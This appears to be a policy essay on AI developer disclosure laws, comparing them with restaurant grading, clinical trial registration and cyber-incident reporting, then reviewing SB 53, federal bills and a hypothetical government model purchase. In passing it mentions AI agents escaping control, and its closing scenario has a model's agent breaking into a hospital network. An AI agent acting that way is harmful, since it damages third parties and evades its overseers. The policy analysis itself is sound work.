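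*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, reanalysed the health result with more hospital data and found that it did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Admissions fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but there is no good evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

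AI developers, like restaurants, care about their reputations and compete for customers who can leave, but their disclosures are harder to compare. A public inspector grades each restaurant, and a diner can read the grade in a second. A developer writes its own system card, and there is no common scale for comparing it with a rival's. Diners also protect themselves by avoiding a dirty kitchen, whereas a customer who chooses the developer with the best-guarded model weights gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Researchers could misjudge the effect of restaurant grades on food poisoning, which sends people to hospital every week, and they will find it far harder to measure the effect of AI disclosure on catastrophes that may never have happened.

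Disclosure can change a supplier's behaviour even when its customers cannot go elsewhere. From the late 1990s, American water companies had to send customers an annual report on contaminants. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the large ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations of water standards by 30 to 44 per cent. Customers could not switch, so managers were probably trying to avoid complaints and embarrassment. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies also cut pollution before the public or the press had reacted to their figures.

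This is the most hopeful precedent for AI, because disclosure can work this way even if few people read it. A manager who knows that a test result will appear in a system card has a reason to fix the problem first. However, federal rules defined what counted as a violation for the water companies and required them to test for listed contaminants by approved methods, whereas an AI developer that dislikes a result can often choose a different test.

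### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. Better surgery could have lowered the rate, but so could surgeons turning away the patients most likely to die, because no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see.

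*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and others, 2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published death rates from heart surgery, with those in the rest of the country. The study included patients who did not have surgery, so surgeons' choice of whom to operate on could not skew the comparison. It found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. In a separate survey of Pennsylvania doctors, published in 1996, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

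A difficult test poses the same problem for an AI developer as a high-risk patient did for a surgeon. A developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour finds more of it, so its system card looks worse than that of a rival that barely searched. Developers also have more freedom than the surgeons did, because the states collected the surgeons' data and calculated the death rates, and deaths are not open to interpretation. However, a system card does not reduce a model to a single number, so there is less to manipulate. A good reader can give a developer credit for reporting an alarming result from a demanding test, although headline writers may not.

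### Late results from clinical trials

Clinical trials are the closest comparison to AI safety testing, because in both cases the company that hopes to sell the product pays for the tests and would rather not publish bad results. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. Detailed regulations took effect in 2017.

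DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked whether sponsors obeyed. They downloaded the registry every month from March 2018 to September 2019, as HealthExec describes, and looked for trials whose results were due. Other researchers have measured different groups of trials:

| Trials | Share with results on the registry |
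|---|---|
| **Due under the law, checked to September 2019** | 41% on time; 64% including late results |
| **Analysed by the regulator in 2026** | 70% |
| **At seven California universities, finished 2014–2017** | 46% |
| **Behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs, before the law applied** | 10% |
| **Behind the same kinds of drugs, after it applied** | 100% |

DeVito and colleagues call compliance "poor, and not improving" and think weak enforcement is the likely reason. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). But it issued its first public notice of noncompliance only in 2021 and has taken little public action since, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200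 companies and researchers who appeared to owe results. Congress had made compliance compulsory nearly two decades earlier, but the FDA (2026) says the messages "seek voluntary compliance". Another law firm, King & Spalding (2026), notes that the agency did not say what period its 2026 figure covers, so the rise from 64 to 70 per cent may not be an improvement.

Even a badly enforced law seems to have some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* compares its rate of 46 per cent with 77 per cent in an earlier study of trials covered by federal mandates. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the mandates may not explain the whole gap.

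The drug-approval figures in the last two rows come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. It also found that before the law applied, 17 of 29 trials that had not clearly succeeded went unpublished or appeared in a journal with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, one of six did. The law may not explain this drop, because six trials are very few and medical journals had begun to demand registration in the same period. Still, companies that needed the regulator's approval to sell a drug complied in every case. Cardiac Interventions Today (2020) reports that in the larger study, industry did much better than universities and hospitals, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be on time.

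The leading AI developers are more like drug companies than universities. They are few and rich, they employ compliance lawyers, and someone will notice if a famous model comes out without a system card, so they will probably publish the required documents. Outsiders will find it harder to detect a result missing from a document. Sponsors must register a clinical trial near its start, so DeVito and colleagues could count the trials whose results were never reported. AI developers don't have to register a safety test before running it, so nobody can count the abandoned tests. American developers also don't need a regulator's approval to sell a model, so they lack the incentive that seems to have worked best on drug companies.

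### Cyber incidents at listed companies

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, a decision they must make without unreasonable delay. The rule got more facts out quickly, but some of the disclosures were confusing. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop using the reporting form's material-incident section for incidents they had not found to be material. There does not yet appear to be a good study of whether the rule has made companies more secure.

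Older research on cyber-attacks explains why a disclosure rule might be necessary. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, found that share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month an attack came to light if the company had disclosed it, and by 3.6 per cent if outsiders had discovered it. The paper concludes that managers were hiding the more severe attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment.

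The evidence is somewhat better for state laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data. States adopted these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) could compare identity theft before and after each law. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. Customers who changed their passwords may have contributed as much to this modest reduction as companies that improved their security.

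Many AI incidents are cyber incidents, and some developers are now listed companies, but the SEC rule concerns attacks that endanger the reporting company's own systems. If a listed developer's agent broke into somebody else's servers, the developer might not have to report it, though the victim might. AI developers may also fail to notice an incident, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Similarly, Fung and colleagues found that state rules on reporting medical errors had failed partly because few people are present when an error occurs, and even the doctor may not recognise it.

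### The evidence from AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53, acknowledges that the effects of transparency "are often difficult to measure as they are diffuse and indirect". It relies mostly on historical examples. ExxonMobil's scientists, for example, predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly emphasised uncertainty. The report argues that independent assessment could have given policymakers that evidence in time to act on it.

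That is plausible, but the energy and tobacco cases show that concealment did harm. They don't show that a disclosure law would have prevented it. The first American regulation of tobacco was a disclosure rule. From 1966, cigarette packets had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which the companies had lobbied for in place of something stronger. The report's main success stories are seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules. In all three, governments told companies what to build or decided what they could sell, so they support safety standards more than disclosure.

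According to the report, disclosure should also start a "race to the top", because customers and critics will notice which developers have poor safety practices, but only if someone independent verifies what developers publish. SB 53 doesn't require independent verification. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

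*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most relevant study of that year, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each important change, it examined whether the developer's own account of the revision would have informed a reader of it. Eight of the revisions came with an account. In those eight, 64 per cent of the important changes were "silent", meaning that the account either omitted them or described them only in general terms, such as saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive. Thirty per cent were not mentioned at all.

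Developers failed to properly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. When OpenAI revised its framework, it replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

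Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks. The silent share was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it. Excluding Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover, leaves the later figure at 67 per cent. Zhu rightly declines to draw a causal conclusion from so few revisions. Developers could also fully comply with the law without lowering the silent share, because they must explain why they changed the framework but need not list each change. Another weakness is that AI models did much of the coding, and no human apart from Zhu independently checked it.

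This study examines documents rather than conduct, so it cannot show whether a developer dropped a promise but still acts on it, or kept the promise in writing and ignores it. The study does show a problem early in the action cycle, because readers cannot respond to a change they have not noticed.

Changes in conduct will also be hard to measure because the new laws may require little that is new. CSIS finds that the bills which became law were the modest ones that resembled existing industry practice. If the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, a law that requires them may change little at first. Its main benefit could come years later, when commercial pressure would otherwise lead a developer to stop publishing. Researchers could measure that benefit only if they knew what the developer would have done without the law. A simpler study would compare the frequency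 of late system cards before and after January 2026, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Formality, candour and attackers

The main complaint about SB 53 is that a company can follow it without becoming any safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a developer could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce such a risk if it found one in a model already on sale. The developer could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

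Some evidence supports the last point. Zhu found that developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75 per cent of the existing commitments they materially changed, but they also added 173 new ones. The complaint is weaker as an argument against having the law at all. A company that admitted doing nothing would alarm its customers and insurers. Published assurances can also be used against a company in court, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows, so disclosure can have legal consequences even when the disclosure law itself is weak.

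One complaint about disclosure is that it punishes honesty. If OpenAI had investigated less carefully, its report would have given the plaintiffs in the lawsuit less to cite. Compulsory disclosure helps a little, because a company that must publish can't avoid criticism by staying silent, but it can still avoid looking for problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and suggests that protection from penalties can help.

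The best-known example of leniency for self-reporting is in aviation. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, and those who report an accidental violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but does not appear to offer developers similar leniency. The aviation system would be hard to copy in full because pilots usually report ordinary mistakes. A developer's report might reveal that it had put thousands of people at risk, and few voters would accept that reporting this should spare it a penalty.

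The California report argues that developers can safely publish general facts about a risk, particularly one that other models have already demonstrated, but should give those who can fix a specific flaw time to do so before it becomes public. Research on ordinary software suggests that the prospect of publication is itself useful. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that software companies were about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public. Publication also informs attackers, so researchers commonly warn the company first and set a date for publication.

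Attackers can exploit a disclosure duty to put pressure on their victims. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV claimed to have stolen data from the software company MeridianLink, and complained to the SEC that the company had not reported the theft, hoping to make it pay. The SEC's four-day reporting rule did not take effect until the following month. As protections, the rule lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and lets the US attorney general delay a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

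## Which reforms are proposed, and which gaps would they close?

Most of the reforms under discussion in late 2026 would give regulators more information about what happens inside AI companies, but very few would reveal what governments have agreed with those companies or who has reserved which computers. In the United States, eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

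*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump can still veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about thirty Republican votes in the House and eleven in the Senate.

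### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei outlined a federal law. Constantin reports that it would require developers to assess the risks each time they started training or internally deploying a new frontier model. This assessment could come months before the release that triggers California's transparency report. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The most sensitive material would go to evaluators or regulators and might never be published, according to a point-by-point list in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile blog post.

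Amodei also wants mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's internal use as well as its release. He suggests that CAISI, the federal testing centre, set the thresholds. In June, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If Congress gave CAISI these powers without requiring it to publish, the agency could block or allow a model without outsiders seeing the evidence.

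An earlier Anthropic proposal had firmer deadlines. Developers would have to publish risk reports at least twice a year and tell the agency about any serious security incident within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator. To stop them from picking the most lenient one, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

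thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write a rule for them that a determined company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Other critics think that Amodei wants to burden his competitors. Hot Air quotes one who says that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. If that is right, the draft would reach well beyond the frontier, but Congress could fix most of the problem by adding a revenue test like California's.

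OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI and other large developers. A company's support for national rules doesn't show how much it is willing to disclose, because a national law could go further than California's or replace it with a weaker one.

### The bills in Congress

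The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the main House bill. It would require large developers to publish a framework covering decisions about internal use and to undergo an annual independent audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, also lists model cards and incident reports among the requirements. The very largest developers would also face continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.

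Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, which would exempt more developers. The summary from Trahan's office does not describe a matching power to lower them, which could matter if smaller models become dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law needs to let an agency adjust which models and incidents are covered, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees on the change.

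Trahan is rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not yet signed on to her changes. Her version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also subject developers to audits and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build new models with few people involved, Lau and colleagues report. These changes address the main worry about internal deployment more directly than the July version did. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report any loss of control over AI agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

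Under the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, licensed organisations would audit large developers twice a year and report to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also freeze state AI laws for three years.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think disclosure and audits are not enough. Their bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal safety agency. The ban would need a lot of disclosure to work, because the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, and an agency could hardly judge that without test results from unreleased models.

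### The case for a single light rule

The Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports. In February it also told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill then died, although a House committee had approved it without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

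Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues for consistent state rules. Keith reports that he told a panel on 1 December that conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states. This is a weak objection to the laws on frontier models, which put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though it may be true of AI law in general.

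CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the cost of publishing a safety framework.

Trahan and Amodei would let states go further than the federal law, but it would be hard to decide which state rules do. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident were fifteen days, and a state required a report within three but let the developer redact more of it. A regulator would call the state's rule more protective, a journalist might call it less protective, and companies would probably have to wait for a court to decide.

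### Governments and compute

The table compares the main proposals. "None known" means that published descriptions of a proposal mention no such duty.

| Proposal | Internal deployment | Limited release | Secret government arrangements | Compute agreements | Papers and time for legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's principles** | Risk assessment beforehand | Assessed before outsiders get access | None known | None known | None known |
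| **FRONTIER Act, July version** | Published framework must cover it | Depends on when the model card is due | None known | None known | None known |
| **Trahan's rewrite** | Adds disclosure on self-improvement | Full text not yet public | None known | None known | None known |
| **Burnham's guardrails** | Not specified | Not specified | Developers only | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Stix and colleagues** | System card before use begins | Card exists before outsiders get access | Agencies see the card; the public may not | None known | None known |
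| **AI OVERWATCH Act, committee version** | No | No | No | Chip exports to China and a few other countries | 30 days' notice |

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he wants developers to "tell governments and the public about the risks" and report incidents swiftly. LBC reports that he hopes for international agreement on this in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies. The duty would fall on developers, so it would not require his ministers to publish their agreements with those companies. Most of the other proposals have the same limitation. Their sponsors are mostly responding to dangerous models and to incidents inside AI companies, and governments have little reason to apply the disclosure laws they write to themselves.

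Most of the proposed reforms would not reveal who has bought computing power. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make data centre owners disclose energy use, water use and emissions, according to Crowell & Moring. Readers could use this to roughly estimate a site's capacity, but not to tell who was renting the machines or what the renters were training.

By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The public saw these figures 192 days later, on 19 November, when the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records. Under the committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Congress would have had 30 days' notice before officials granted the licences. An updated version would ban sales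 of the most advanced chips to China, Lau and colleagues report, so notice would matter only for the exports that remained legal.

Legislators are also trying to get better information themselves. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. This may be quick, but the caucus would learn only what those contacts chose to share. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are better for finding out what went wrong than for getting documents before a decision.

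### Ways to disclose a secret

A law can require developers to publish a document now and its sensitive passages later. For each passage it removes, the developer sets a release date or names an event that will end the need for secrecy, such as the repair of a software flaw. The passage becomes public at that point unless the developer obtains an extension. This works for prices, launch dates and repairable flaws, but not for instructions for making a weapon, which could be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. California already makes developers keep their unredacted texts for five years, so its legislature could add a release date without requiring them to write anything new.

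Some facts are better suited to a confidential filing with a public summary. California already has the confidential part for internal use of models, since developers send their risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to the statutory text at CounselStack, so the office could publish an annual count of internal-use incidents from information it already collects. If regulators want to publish more than a count, they should probably write the summary themselves, because developers have often omitted important changes when describing their own frameworks.

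An independent reviewer can also check the redactions. Illinois's auditors will see the full text, but they cannot order a developer to restore a passage. A judge or a panel with security clearance could have that power. Each extra reader could leak the text, and the review can take a long time, as it did over the Canadian laboratory. A deadline of perhaps thirty days would help, after which the passage would be published unless the reviewer had upheld the redaction. A reviewer would not catch the problem thezvi describes, though, because a company with a second, private framework has nothing to redact from the public one.

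Legislatures mostly have to choose how to count the days in a notice period. If, on 17 September 2026, British ministers had given the Commons 21 days' notice of an agreement, the period would have ended on 8 October, before MPs returned from recess. Counting only sitting days, as the law on treaties does, would have extended it to at least the middle of November, a long delay for a contract covering a model that may have a successor by the spring. A rule could instead count calendar days but require a committee to meet during the period, even in a recess.

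Any notice rule needs an exception for emergencies, and officials will be tempted to overuse it. American law lets the president skip the waiting period for arms sales in an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. An expiry date makes such an exception harder to abuse. The FRONTIER Act sets one for Commerce Department orders that suspend a dangerous model. A provisional order lapses after about 45 days, while a final one generally lasts up to 90 and is renewable, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. Congress could limit secrecy in the same way, by letting officials begin an urgent purchase at once but requiring them to hand over the papers within 45 days. This would do little to limit secrecy if a department could extend its own deadline.

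### One purchase under two proposals

Suppose an American developer publishes its six-monthly risk report on 1 January 2027. It finishes a model on 1 February and starts using it internally that day. On 1 March a federal department buys six months' early access and reserves a quarter of a publicly funded supercomputer to run the model. On 3 May one of the model's agents breaks into a hospital's network from that supercomputer, and the developer notices the same day. The developer releases the model to the general public on 1 September.

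| Who learns | Anthropic's proposals | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator or outside evaluator** | Risks of internal use by 1 February; the break-in by 18 May | Risks through continuing assessments, if the developer is large enough; the break-in through an incident report |
| **The public** | The break-in at some point after 3 May, if it counts as serious; a new risk report by 1 July | The framework is already online; a model card in March or September, depending on whether one customer counts as deployment |
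| **Congress** | Nothing earlier than the public, unless somebody tells it | The same |
| **Anyone outside, about the purchase and the supercomputer** | No date | No date |

Ordinary contract notices might show the price of early access, but they don't have to show how much of the supercomputer the department has taken, so researchers who had hoped to use it might be the first to find out.

Anthropic's plan would delay the developer but not the department. The developer could not use the model to improve its successors until sometime between 2 April and 2 May. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the model after the break-in, but only if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, and harm to one hospital's network might not qualify. An order issued on 4 May would lapse around 18 June, and a 90-day final order could then run until 16 September, which would postpone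 the release. The secretary would also have to decide whether to suspend a model that another part of the government was using.

Neither proposal gives Congress a say in the purchase. Congress could extend the 30-day notice in the AI OVERWATCH Act to cover such contracts. For example, committees would receive the draft contract and computing figures on 1 March, and the department would get access on 31 March. The public could read a redacted contract that day and the rest on 1 September, when rivals would gain little from knowing a release was coming.

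The department would have to wait a month to use the model, and any flaws it wanted the model to find in the department's own software would stay open for that time. Dozens of legislators and staff would also know about an unreleased model, and any of them could leak the news or, if the developer were publicly traded, use it to trade the developer's shares. With an emergency exception, the department could start on 1 March and send the committees the papers by 15 April. The committees could not object beforehand, but they would still have eighteen days to ask who was watching the agents before one of them reached the hospital.
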